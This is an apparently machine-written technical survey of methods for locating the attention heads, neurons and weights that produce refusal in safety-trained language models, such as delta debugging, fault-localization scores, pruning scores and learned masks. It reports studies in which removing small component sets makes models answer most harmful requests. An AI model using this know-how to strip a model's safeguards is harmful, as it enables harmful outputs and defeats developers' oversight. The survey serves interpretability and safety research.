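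This estimate is probably optimistic for a language model. The first tests remove half of the components, and a model may produce nonsense with half its heads missing, whichever half is removed. If every test failed until the groups were single components, the search would use about 4n tests before removing anything. At one minute per test, this would take almost three days for 1,000 heads and more than seven years for a million neurons. A search over neurons therefore needs a much faster test, such as measuring the probability of a refusal phrase at the first token, or a shorter list to start from.

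### Starting with better groups

In the example with components 3 and 6, all ten tests of a group alone failed, while four of the six tests of larger complements passed. *Probabilistic delta debugging*, or ProbDD, never tests a group alone. It gives each component a probability of being necessary, and at each step tries to remove the group with the highest expected gain, which is the size of the group times the chance that it contains nothing necessary. If every component has probability p, removing s of them has an expected gain of s(1 − p)ˢ. When a removal fails, the probabilities of the components in that group go up. With a starting probability of 0.25, the search tries to remove groups of four. A failure raises the probability to 0.37 and reduces the next groups to two. Another failure raises it to 0.61, and the search then tries to remove single components.

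Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, compared ProbDD with ddmin on 76 minimization problems. ProbDD took 27% less time and 52% fewer tests, with no significant difference in the size of the results. They also found that the probabilities contribute very little. Each round of failures multiplies them by about 1.58, so the group sizes can be calculated in advance. A version that only counts rounds performed as well, and removing the random choices made no significant difference. The improvement came from not testing groups on their own and not retrying removals that had already failed.

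Like a single pass of elimination, ProbDD doesn't retry removals. If the test isn't monotone, it may therefore keep a component that has become unnecessary, so it doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal set.

ProbDD has an advantage for language models that it doesn't have for crashing programs. A researcher who expects about 10 of 1,000 heads to matter could start with a probability of 0.01 for each head, which gives groups of about 100 heads. The first test would then remove a tenth of the heads instead of half, so the model would be more likely to keep producing sensible text.

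The groups can also be improved by balancing them by weight instead of by number of components. *WDD* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2024) gives each part of a program a weight equal to its length, because a long part is more likely to contain something essential. Its version of ddmin then makes the groups about equal in total weight. For one compiler bug, splitting by number had produced groups of between 5 and 8,752 tokens. When used inside a method that works down through the levels of a program's structure, weighted ddmin took 51% less time than ordinary ddmin and gave results 9% smaller. Inside a similar method that also uses the language's grammar, the reductions were only 7% and 1%.

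Size could serve the same purpose in a mixed list of heads and MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 24 times as many weights as an attention head. But components of the same type are usually equal in size, so weighting them by size changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues' reasoning suggests using a prior importance score instead, such as the difference in a neuron's activation between refused and answered prompts. High-scoring neurons would go into small groups and thousands of low-scoring ones into a single group, which the search might remove in one test. A poor score would waste tests, but the result would still be 1-minimal. If the model has several sufficient sets, the score could also influence which one the search returns.

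### When the same set passes once and fails the next time

Even ddmin needs the same set of components to give the same result every time it is tested. Tests of refusal often fail this requirement, because models usually generate text partly at random and judges make mistakes. This problem goes beyond inconsistency in Zeller's sense, since repeated tests of the same set can each give a definite result and still disagree.

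Suppose a set of components passes a test if the model, with only that set left in place, refuses at least 80% of 200 harmful prompts, drawn afresh each time. A set that would produce refusals on 83% of all such prompts fails about 11% of the time, and one that would produce refusals on 77% passes about 18% of the time. A wrong failure merely delays the search, provided a later round tries the same removal again. A wrong pass is worse, because ddmin never puts a component back. The risk of a wrong pass grows with the number of tests. If each bad removal has a 1% chance of passing by luck, a search that tries 200 of them has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

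In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) faced this problem with a lift-control system and a simulated robot, both of which could behave differently on identical inputs. They repeatedly halved the sequence of events leading up to a failure, rather than using full ddmin. Their basic method ran each shortened sequence 30 times, then used statistical tests to check that the failure was of the same kind and occurred about as often as before.

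A version intended to save computation ran each sequence once and accepted it provisionally if the failure appeared. If not, it ran the sequence another 30 times. It also kept an archive of earlier sequences so that it could go back if a provisional result turned out to be wrong, and it checked the final sequence with repeated runs. For the lifts, this version had a lower median running time in all six scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The archive is the most useful part to copy in a search for refusal components, because it lets the search recover from a wrong provisional result.

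A simpler remedy is to use the same prompts every time and have the model always choose its most probable next word. If the judge is also deterministic, each set of components always gets the same result, and ddmin's guarantee holds again. But it holds only for those prompts, and the search may have kept or removed components because of peculiarities in them, which only a test on new prompts would reveal.

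### What researchers have tried on neural networks

No published study appears to have run ddmin over the heads or neurons of a safety-trained model, so ddmin's speed and reliability on refusal are unknown, and the figures above are estimates.

Researchers have used ddmin on the inputs of neural networks. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to the worked examples in a language model's prompt. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja, Zheng and colleagues took code that a network had correctly classified as vulnerable and kept shortening it as long as the network still gave the same answer. The remaining code often no longer contained the vulnerability. When they counted a detection only if the shortened code still contained the vulnerability, the share of vulnerable programs detected fell from more than 90% to around 60%. A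 search over components carries a similar risk, because a small set can pass the test for reasons unrelated to how the full model does the task.

*DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) shrinks neural networks to find bugs in network verifiers. It starts with a network on which two verifiers disagree and simplifies it for as long as a verifier still gives a wrong answer. Across 13 cases, it removed an average of 96.8% of the neurons. Most of the networks went from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13, and the largest went from 9,326 to 12.

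These figures are weak evidence of how few neurons a behaviour needs. The search preserved an error in the verifier, and the small network could behave quite differently from the original on most inputs. The method also merged neurons and whole layers instead of only deleting them, so many of the remaining neurons were mixtures of old ones. Elsaleh and Katz compared five ways of choosing which neurons to merge first. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 37% to 76%, but all five removed about 96% of the neurons. A good order saved tests without making the final network noticeably smaller, and this may also be true of other searches.

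In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) borrow only one part of delta debugging, the comparison between working and failing runs. They studied small transformers for images and tables, including some with a backdoor, which makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a hidden pattern. In one preliminary experiment, they took 100 images on which the backdoor worked and zeroed the model's attention to the part of each image containing the pattern. The backdoor then worked on only 3. When they did the same to other parts of the images, one at a time, it still worked on an average of 99.3.

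AtPatch uses a separate network, trained on pairs of clean and compromised inputs, to detect abnormal attention and replace it with an average from clean inputs. It locates the part of an input that receives too much attention, but it doesn't identify the attention heads responsible, split anything into groups, or search for a minimal set.

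## Spectrum-based fault localization: scoring components by when they are active

Spectrum-based fault localization runs only the original model, whereas delta debugging has to run a newly altered model for every test. It records which components are active on each prompt and gives each one a suspiciousness score, which is higher the more closely the component's activity is associated with refusal. The scores rank all the components, and the researcher decides how far down the list to go.

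### Scoring the lines of a program

Programmers use the method when a program passes some of its tests and fails others. A tool records which lines run in each test, and this record is called the program's spectrum. The method assumes that a faulty line runs in a larger share of the failing tests than of the passing ones. Each line has four counts:

- AF, the failing tests in which it ran;
- AP, the passing tests in which it ran;
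- NF, the failing tests in which it did not run;
- NP, the passing tests in which it did not run.

Many formulas turn these counts into a score. Three common ones are given below, where F is the number of failing tests (AF + NF) and P is the number of passing tests (AP + NP):

- Tarantula = (AF/F) / (AF/F + AP/P)
- Ochiai = AF / √(F × (AF + AP))
- D* = AF³ / (AP + NF)

Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that ran the line with the share of passing tests that ran it. Ochiai measures the overlap between the tests that ran the line and the tests that failed. D* raises AF, the number of failing tests that ran the line, to a power, then divides the result by the number of passing tests that ran the line plus the number of failing tests that did not. Researchers can choose the exponent, and some use 2 instead of 3.

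Suppose that a program for printing bills fails 4 of its 10 tests because of a mistake in the line that applies discounts.

| Line | AF | AP | NF | NP | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read the order | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 10.7 |
| apply the discount | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 64 |
| apply a voucher | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 4 |
| add delivery | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

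Ochiai and D* rank the faulty line first. Tarantula ranks the voucher line first because it never ran in a passing test, even though it ran in only half of the failing ones.

### From lines to neurons

In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied these formulas to neural networks that classify images. Unlike a program, which may skip some lines of code, a network computes every neuron on every input, so they counted a neuron as active when its activation was above a fixed threshold. They counted an image as a failing test when the network misclassified it. The four counts make up the neuron's *hit spectrum*. They ranked the neurons by score, broke ties in favour of the neuron nearer the output, and took the top k.

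Nobody knew which neurons were at fault, so the researchers couldn't check the ranking directly. Instead, they slightly altered images that the network classified correctly, to raise the activations of the top-ranked neurons. If those neurons were a source of errors, the network should make more mistakes on these images than on images altered to raise the activations of random neurons from similar layers.

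On three small digit-recognition networks, all three formulas beat choosing neurons at random. In one of these networks, with ten neurons targeted, accuracy on the altered images was 20% to 23% with the formulas and 75% with random neurons. Tarantula and Ochiai also beat random choice on three larger object-recognition networks, but D* did not. In one of those, accuracy was 20% with Tarantula, 16% with Ochiai, 90% with D* and 79% with random neurons.

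Eniser and colleagues concluded that training had left the most suspicious neurons with poor weights. That doesn't follow, because exciting a neuron can cause new errors whether or not it caused the old ones. They didn't ablate the neurons to see whether the original errors went away. The image alterations were also imprecise. On the digit networks, images altered to excite the most suspicious neuron also raised the activations of most of the top ten (78% with Tarantula and 90% with Ochiai).

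In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee objected that scoring neurons separately ignores how an error passes from layer to layer. They first used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output backwards and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions. In each layer, they kept the smallest group of neurons whose contributions added up to more than 70% of the output. They scored only these neurons, then linked the k highest-scoring ones in each layer into a path. This prevents neurons that are active but don't contribute to the decision from getting high scores.

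The best version of the path method had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for the older method. But it also altered the images differently, exciting the path one layer at a time. On one object-recognition network, using Tarantula and k = 50, accuracy on the altered images was 49% with the older method and 21% with the path method. Exciting the same path neurons all at once gave an accuracy of 78%, so the path did worse than the older method at causing errors. These results are better evidence about how to alter images than about which neurons are at fault.

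### The same statistic in searches for safety neurons

A researcher would apply the method to refusal by counting refused prompts as failing tests. No published study appears to have used Tarantula, Ochiai or D* to find the components behind a language model's refusals. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) uses Tarantula to predict the failures of robot-control models, but it scores voxels (small cubes of space) rather than model components. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), work on repairing ordinary neural networks has followed the pattern of spectrum-based localization, while methods for repairing code-writing language models estimate each neuron's effect on the output. For example, *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) looks for "buggy neurons" using gradients, which measure how much a small change in a neuron would change the result.

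Safety researchers compute nearly the same statistic as Tarantula under another name. A *contrastive screen* compares each neuron's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Let h be the share of harmful prompts on which a neuron is active, and b the share of harmless ones. If the model refuses exactly the harmful prompts, the Tarantula score is h/(h + b). The simplest contrastive score is h − b. Tarantula is above 0.5 exactly when h − b is above 0, so both scores show which group of prompts activates the neuron more often. However, they can rank neurons differently. For example, a neuron that is active on 2% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones gets the highest possible Tarantula score, 1, but a contrastive score of only 0.02.

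Using average activations instead of the two shares removes the need for a threshold. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) ranks neurons by the difference between the two averages. *NeST* (2026) trains a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their neuron activations, and uses the classifier's weight for each neuron as that neuron's score.

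In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a contrastive screen on models that accept text, images and audio, using 472 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones for each type of input.

1. They averaged each neuron's activation over the harmful prompts and multiplied it by the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The size of the result is the neuron's score.
2. They listed the top 3% of neurons in each layer.
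3. They made the same list for the harmless prompts and removed its members from the first list.

They then switched off the remaining neurons. With text prompts, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against one model, VITA-1.5, rose from 10.0% to 58.4%. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer left it at 9.8%. Switching off only the neurons that were on the final lists for all three types of input raised the average success rate from 27.7% to 46.5%, while accuracy on a general benchmark went from 35.7% to 35.8%. These results are much stronger evidence than the altered images gave, because they show that the model's refusals depend on the group. They don't show that each neuron in the group matters, and the size of the group depends on the choice of 3%. By comparison, Herring and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons in the whole model.

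Subtracting one list from another also loses information. Suppose a neuron needs a score of at least 5 to get onto either list. A neuron that scores 5.1 on harmful prompts and 4.9 on harmless ones stays in the final set, while one that scores 20 and 5.5 drops out. Ranking neurons by the difference between the two scores would put the second neuron far ahead.

The labels are also a problem, because fault localization groups runs by their outcome, whereas Yu and colleagues grouped prompts by whether they were harmful. One of their other models, Qwen2.5-Omni, complied with 51.2% of the harmful text-and-image prompts in the part of the benchmark they kept for evaluation. It probably complied with about half of those used in the screen too, so the harmful group included many prompts that the model didn't refuse. A neuron can score well on such data by responding to harmful content, even if it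 plays no part in refusal. Comparing refused with answered prompts, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did in their study of vision-language models, is closer to the original method.

### What activity cannot show

Even with the right labels, a neuron can be active whenever the model refuses and have no effect on the refusal. Suppose neuron D detects a harmful request and activates neuron R, which produces the refusal, and neuron S, which only makes the reply more formal. All three are active on the same prompts, so they have the same four counts and tie under every formula. But removing S would not change whether the model refuses. Exact ties are rare with continuous activations, but the ranking then depends on how strongly each neuron fires, which may have little to do with its function.

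Herring and colleagues also ran their screen on models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They found neurons with similar differences in activity, but changing those neurons had no effect on refusal, which is rare in such models anyway. The differences in activity still show that neurons can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in a model that has barely learned to refuse.

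Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested a ranking by activity more directly. They ranked rows of weights in Llama 3.1 8B by the average size of the one number each row outputs, measured on ordinary text. The ranking was stable, since 8 text samples gave almost the same order as 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it was a poor guide to which rows the model could do without. Zeroing the lowest 30% of rows gave a perplexity of about 140,000, compared with 98 when they ranked the rows with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each row's effect on the output.

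They also looked for rows whose removal would make the instruction-tuned version of the model refuse more harmful prompts. Removing rows chosen by estimated effect raised refusal of hateful requests from 49% to at least 82%, while removing rows chosen by activity lowered it to 12%. Activity here meant raw size, with no comparison between harmful and harmless prompts. The result is therefore a reason to distrust the first step of a screen like Yu and colleagues', but it doesn't test the subtraction that follows.

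The scores can also miss components that are necessary for refusal. A neuron that is active on every prompt gets a Tarantula score of 0.5 and a difference of 0, however much refusal depends on it. Yu and colleagues remove many such neurons when they subtract the harmless list, and Herring and colleagues discard any neuron that is among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts. Excluding these neurons makes sense when the aim is to find neurons specific to refusal, because removing the others from the model would damage ordinary answers too. But the top-ranked neurons are then unlikely to be a sufficient set, because a model reduced to them would lack much of what is necessary for processing the prompt.

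Similarly, a neuron that suppresses refusal might be active on harmless prompts and silent on harmful ones, which would give it a Tarantula score near 0. Herring and colleagues would find it because they rank neurons by absolute difference. *NeST* keeps only neurons whose activity points towards harm, so it would miss this one.

### Scoring effects instead of activity

Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality-Based Fault Localization* that association is the wrong thing to measure, because a programmer wants to know what caused the failure. They instead use a quantity called *responsibility*. When this is applied to refusal, a component's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest breaking set that contains it and has no unnecessary members, or 0 if no such set exists.

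In the example with D, R and S, removing either D or R stops the refusal, so each has a responsibility of 1, while S has 0. If either of two heads can trigger refusal alone, each has a responsibility of ½, because refusal stops only when both are removed. A neuron that is active on every prompt also has a responsibility of 1 if refusal can't happen without it.

The definition solves the problem of association but brings back the search over sets of components. Navaratnarajah and colleagues therefore test only a sample of possible changes to a program. If a change alters the failure, the lines it touched have some responsibility. If no sampled change alters it, an untested combination still might. They also lower the score of changes that make passing tests fail. On a standard collection of real bugs in Java programs, their tool ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than the best existing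 tools given the same changes to test. Those tools also worked by altering the program, so the comparison doesn't show how much the approach improves on spectra.

A compromise that takes less compute is to shortlist neurons by their activity and then measure the effects of only those neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) contrasts activations to find candidate neurons, then confirms their effect with activation patching.

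### Combining spectra with delta debugging

Spectrum-based localization needs many passing and failing tests, but a programmer may have only one input that triggers the bug. In *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Kapugama (2026) uses ddmin to generate the other tests. As ddmin reduces the failing input, it produces a series of shorter inputs, each of which passes or fails, and Kapugama uses all of them to score the program's lines.

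One of Kapugama's examples is a five-line program that should count the letters "a" and "e" in a word but checks for "a" and "d". Starting from "accurate", ddmin produces four failing inputs ("accurate", "rate", "te" and "e") and three passing ones ("accu", "ra" and "t"). The line that adds 1 to the count runs in two of the failing cases and two of the passing ones, so its Tarantula score is 0.43. The other four lines, including the faulty one, run in every case, so each scores 0.50.

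Line scores did about as badly across all 136 programs in the study. A programmer following the ranking would have had to read a median of about half the program's lines to find the fault, no better than chance. Kapugama then combined the line scores with scores for the program's conditions, such as whether a letter is in a list. With the best formulas, this cut the median to 19%. The poor result for lines may not carry over to neurons, because a neuron being above its threshold is more like a condition being true than like a line running.

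The same could be done for refusal. *DDOR* (2026) already applies delta debugging to refused prompts to find a phrase that triggers a refusal by itself. The search produces fragments of one prompt, some refused and some answered. These two groups would differ less in topic and style than two separate collections of prompts do, so if a researcher scored neurons by their activations on each fragment, fewer irrelevant neurons should score well. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a researcher would need many starting prompts to avoid finding neurons that matter for only one of them.

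### Cost

The main advantage of all these scores is that one pass through the model per prompt measures every component at once. The screen by Yu and colleagues needs 1,472 prompts for each type of input, whether the model has a thousand neurons or a million. That is fewer than four ddmin tests use at 400 prompts each, and ddmin needed about 2,900 tests for a million neurons even in the favourable case. Screening by outcome takes slightly more compute, because each prompt also needs a reply or a first-token measurement to show whether the model refuses.

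A screen could therefore give ddmin a shorter list to start from. If every test failed until the groups were single neurons, a shortlist of 2,000 would cut the time before ddmin removed anything from more than seven years to less than six days, at one test per minute. Ablating the whole shortlist first would be worthwhile. If the model still refuses, the neurons outside the list can produce the behaviour without it, and ddmin would remove every neuron on the list. If the model stops refusing, ddmin can find which listed neurons are enough, but only with all the unlisted ones still in place.

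## Ablation searches: ranking, greedy selection and learned masks

Ablation searches remove components and measure what changes. This avoids a problem with scores based on activity, which can rank a neuron highly even if the model refuses just as often without it. The results of an ablation search depend on how it combines the measurements. Researchers use "greedy" for three different procedures.

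### Three procedures called greedy

In the pseudocode below, loss(X) is the fall in the refusal rate when the search removes the set X from the full model.

```
RANK AND CUT
for each component c:
    score[c] = loss({c})
return the k components with the highest scores

ADD WITH RESCORING
G = {}
repeat k times:
    for each component c outside G:
        score[c] = loss(G + {c})
    add the component with the highest score to G
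return G

ELIMINATE BACKWARDS
S = all components
repeat:
    for each component c in S:
        if S without c passes the test: take c out of S
until a whole pass takes nothing out
return S
```

The first two procedures look for a breaking set of a size the researcher chooses in advance. The third looks for a sufficient set, and the test determines its size. Only the third has a guarantee, which is that the set it returns is 1-minimal.

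Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt. Head A detects harmful words and passes the signal to head B, while head C works by a separate route. Removing A lowers the refusal rate by 30 points, removing B lowers it by 28, and removing both lowers it by 30, because they are two steps of the same process. Removing C lowers it by 20 points, and removing A and C lowers it by 50. With k = 2, rank and cut returns {A, B}, which gives a 30-point drop. Adding with rescoring selects A and then C, because removing B has no further effect once A is gone, and this gives a 50-point drop. Rescoring can also find backup components, which affect refusal only after another component is removed. If the test requires 95% refusal, backward elimination keeps all three heads.

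One evaluation means running an altered model on the whole set of prompts. The number needed for n components is:

| Procedure | Evaluations | 1,024 heads | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| rank and cut | n | 1,024 | 1 million |
| add with rescoring, k = 5 | kn − k(k − 1)/2 | 5,110 | about 5 million |
| eliminate backwards | from n to n(n + 1)/2 | 1,024 to 524,800 | 1 million to 500 billion |

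Rescoring is practical for a handful of heads. For neurons or single weights, nearly every published search ranks the components once and applies a cutoff, and most estimate the effects of ablation instead of running the ablations.

### One head, or three

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early search for safety heads that adds heads one at a time and rescores the rest after each addition. It covers two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, each with 1,024 heads.

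Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a head:

Ships(q, h) = D(p(q) ‖ p(q without h))

Here q is a harmful query, h is a head, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The researchers removed the highest-scoring head for each query and generated a reply. On average over three datasets, the share of harmful queries answered rose from 4% to 64% for Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% for Vicuna.

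The head could differ from query to query, so they also made a version of the score for a whole dataset. It collects the final layer's activations on all the harmful queries, finds the main patterns in them, and measures the angles between those patterns with and without the head. Their search algorithm, Sahara, starts with an empty group and adds the head that gives the group the largest score, rescoring every head each time. They usually stopped at five heads or fewer. For Llama 2, the share of harmful queries answered rose by this many percentage points:

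| Heads removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Instruct | 63 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| JailbreakBench | 58 | 65 | 68 | 62 | 63 |

A single head accounts for most of the effect. When the researchers removed more than three heads, the model sometimes produced nonsense, which they did not count as answering.

Both versions of Ships measure how much the model changes, but not in which direction. A head could therefore score highly even if removing it made the model incoherent or made it refuse more firmly. Zhou and colleagues argue that an aligned model's refusals are so uniform that any departure from them is probably a step towards answering. Measuring refusal itself avoids relying on this assumption. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) did so when ablating heads one by one in reasoning models, and so identified heads that suppress refusal. Ablating 3% of those heads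 brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%.

The choice of ablation affected the results even more. The figures in the table come from making a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it still writes to the residual stream but can't pick out particular words. When Zhou and colleagues instead shrank the head's output almost to zero, the share of queries answered rose by at most 3 percentage points after removing up to five heads in the dataset-level search. The top-ten lists from the two kinds of ablation also had hardly any heads in common.

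Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads matter because they extract information about harm. That may be right, but if refusal needed this information, removing the head's output should have weakened refusal too. Alternatively, a head with uniform attention may feed misleading values to later layers, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. In that case, some of the "safety heads" could disrupt refusal when they malfunction, even though refusal doesn't normally depend on them.

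The researchers accepted an indirect score because Ships takes little computing time. Their search took 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that generate a full reply after each ablation.

### Subtracting utility from safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched over single weights, which they call neurons. Llama 2 7B Chat has over six billion weights, so they couldn't ablate each one. They borrowed two scores from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a model smaller:

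- SNIP = |w × ∂L/∂w|, where w is the weight and L is the model's loss on a given reply, which is lower when the model finds the reply more likely. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
- Wanda = |w| × the size of the input that the weight receives.

They computed each score on two datasets. The safety data contained harmful instructions with refusals, and the utility data contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers. In each row of a weight matrix, they listed the q% of weights with the highest safety scores, then dropped from the list any that were also in the top p% for utility. For example, the top 5% of a row of 4,096 weights is about 205 weights. If 100 of them are also in the top p% for utility, 105 remain, or 2.6% of the row.

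Without the subtraction, removing the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the refusals, but average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. With the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights made the model answer nearly all the harmful prompts while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

The 3% figure depends on several choices. The researchers tried many values of p and q and reported the best trade-offs between lost refusals and retained accuracy. A stricter limit on accuracy, or a different definition of lost refusal, would have given another figure. Removing less than 1% was enough when they counted only prompts with adversarial additions or manipulated sampling of the reply. They also scored each weight with all the others in place and then removed about 200 million together, so the scores cannot show how many of those weights mattered once the rest were gone.

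Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the top safety weights would preserve refusal when they fine-tuned the model on 50 ordinary examples. The model answered 91% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning, both with no weights frozen and with 48% frozen. Freezing 67% lowered the figure to 85%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. If so, removing a set of weights can break refusal even though freezing the same set doesn't preserve it.

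### Neurons that matter on every harmful prompt

Later work studied newer models and other kinds of components. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, define a neuron as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. They estimate how much removing each neuron would change its layer's output, and call it a safety neuron if the change exceeds a threshold on every harmful prompt in a collection. To save time, they compute the changes for many neurons in parallel instead of running the model once per neuron.

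They switched off about 0.5% of neurons in each of three models and compared the results with those from switching off the same number at random. Harmfulness is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, as judged by keywords, averaged over three datasets. Capability is the average score on a knowledge test (MMLU) and a mathematics test (GSM8K).

| Model | Harmfulness: original | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off | Capability: original | Safety neurons off |
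|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 | 50.3 |

The small loss of capability is surprising because the definition involves no comparison between harmful and harmless prompts. A neuron that is necessary for processing every English sentence should therefore pass the threshold on every harmful prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that some safety neurons also support general abilities, and they excluded these neurons in a later experiment.

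The number of safety neurons also depends on the prompts. Each additional harmful prompt can only remove neurons from the list, so a larger or more varied collection of prompts gives a smaller set. Zhao and colleagues compared five languages and found that the sets for any two typically overlapped by less than 30%. A set found with English prompts may therefore be of little help in explaining why the model refuses in Thai.

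### Expected Safety Impact

The score that Qi and colleagues used to protect refusal during fine-tuning is called Expected Safety Impact (ESI). For a single weight θ, it is:

ESI = |σ × ∂S/∂θ|

S is the average probability, according to a judge model, that replies to harmful prompts are safe. The standard deviation σ, computed from the model's weights, represents how far θ is likely to move. SNIP multiplies by the weight itself instead of σ, because it estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero.

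Generated text consists of discrete tokens, so the safety score S has no ordinary derivative with respect to the model's weights. Qi and colleagues replace each token with a smooth mixture of possible tokens and pass these mixtures to the judge, which lets them backpropagate from S to the weights.

To test the ranking, they added random noise to the top-ranked weights. This disturbs the weights without removing them. In Llama 3 8B, noise in 1% of the weights had these effects on the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded, which was 15.3% in the original model:

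| How they chose the weights | Success rate with noise |
|---|---|
| at random | 15.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 28.5% |
| Wanda | 36.8% |
| SNIP | 37.6% |
| ESI | 59.1% |

The ESI ranking was clearly the best at finding weights that are sensitive to noise, but it gave no obvious place to stop. Disturbing the top 0.1% of weights gave a success rate of 42.4%, and disturbing the top 5% gave 62.0%, so the 1% cut-off is only a convenient choice.

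In ordinary models, many of the highest-scoring weights were in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which determine what information an attention head copies. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, the highest-scoring weights were mostly in the MLP blocks of the late layers.

### Why the locations disagree

Zhao and colleagues instead found 77% of the safety neurons in Llama 2 7B Chat in attention, and switching off those in the first ten layers almost eliminated refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, which copied safety-trained weights into models without safety training, points to MLP blocks. At each step, its searches added the block of MLP weights that increased refusals the most. With seven or eight blocks per model, a full search needed only 28 or 36 evaluations. All six searches, over two pairs of models and three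 benchmarks, chose the same block in the middle of the network first. In five of the six, adding another block could lower refusal, so the best set wasn't necessarily the largest.

Zhou and colleagues gave a safety-trained model the attention weights of its base model, and it stayed almost as safe as before. Yet disabling a single head in the safety-trained model made it much less safe. These results can be compatible, because copying weights detects only what safety training changed, while ablation detects anything that refusal depends on. A head that learned to recognise harmful words before safety training could explain both findings, since refusal would depend on it even if safety training hadn't changed it.

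### Learning which components to keep

The searches so far score components and then choose among them. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the choice trainable by multiplying each component's output by a number, called a mask.

1. Each mask starts close to 1, so the model behaves normally.
2. When the model runs, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, so a component is either fully present or absent.
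3. When the method works out how to improve the masks, it ignores the rounding. This trick, called a straight-through estimator, is necessary because a rounded number doesn't respond to small changes and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce D + λ × (the sum of the masks), where D measures how far the behaviour is from the target and λ sets the price of keeping a component.

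A larger λ gives a smaller set that reproduces the behaviour less well. Yu and colleagues trained the masks on 100 prompts for 100 rounds, or 10,000 prompt runs, and this number doesn't grow with the number of components. Removing the set that the method found in Llama 3.1 8B raised the success rate of harmful requests to 96.9% with rounding during training, but to only 21.1% without it.

For safety, they learned two masks together. One selects a large part of the model that keeps its general abilities but doesn't refuse, and the components outside it form a breaking set. The other selects a small part that should refuse on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the breaking set contained 3.03% of the heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% on prompts like those used in training, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on a separate benchmark. MMLU accuracy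 fell by 5.5 points.

The small part contained 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and no harmful request succeeded against it. Yu and colleagues conclude that this part is sufficient for safety, but the evidence is weak because a model missing about 99% of its components could get the same score by producing nonsense.

The breaking set isn't necessarily minimal either, because gradient descent can settle on a set that a few further removals would improve. Changing the units gave quite different results:

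| Units in the search | Share removed | Success rate on training-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% |
| neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% |
| heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% |

Ablating the neurons found by the search over neurons alone did almost as much damage, with a smaller share of neurons and no whole heads. The set of heads and neurons was therefore probably much larger than necessary.

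### Why the reported shares differ so much

Three of these studies attribute refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.018%, 0.5% and 3% of the model, a more than 160-fold range. According to Eswar and colleagues, other work has traced refusal to a single MLP neuron that is sufficient to produce it.

| Study | Unit | Reported share | How they set the size | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
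| Zhou and colleagues | head | 0.018% of parameters | peak effect, at three heads | 72% |
| Zhao and colleagues | row or column | about 0.5% of neurons | threshold on every prompt | 87% |
| Wei and colleagues | weight | under 3% of weights | trade-off with accuracy | nearly 100% |

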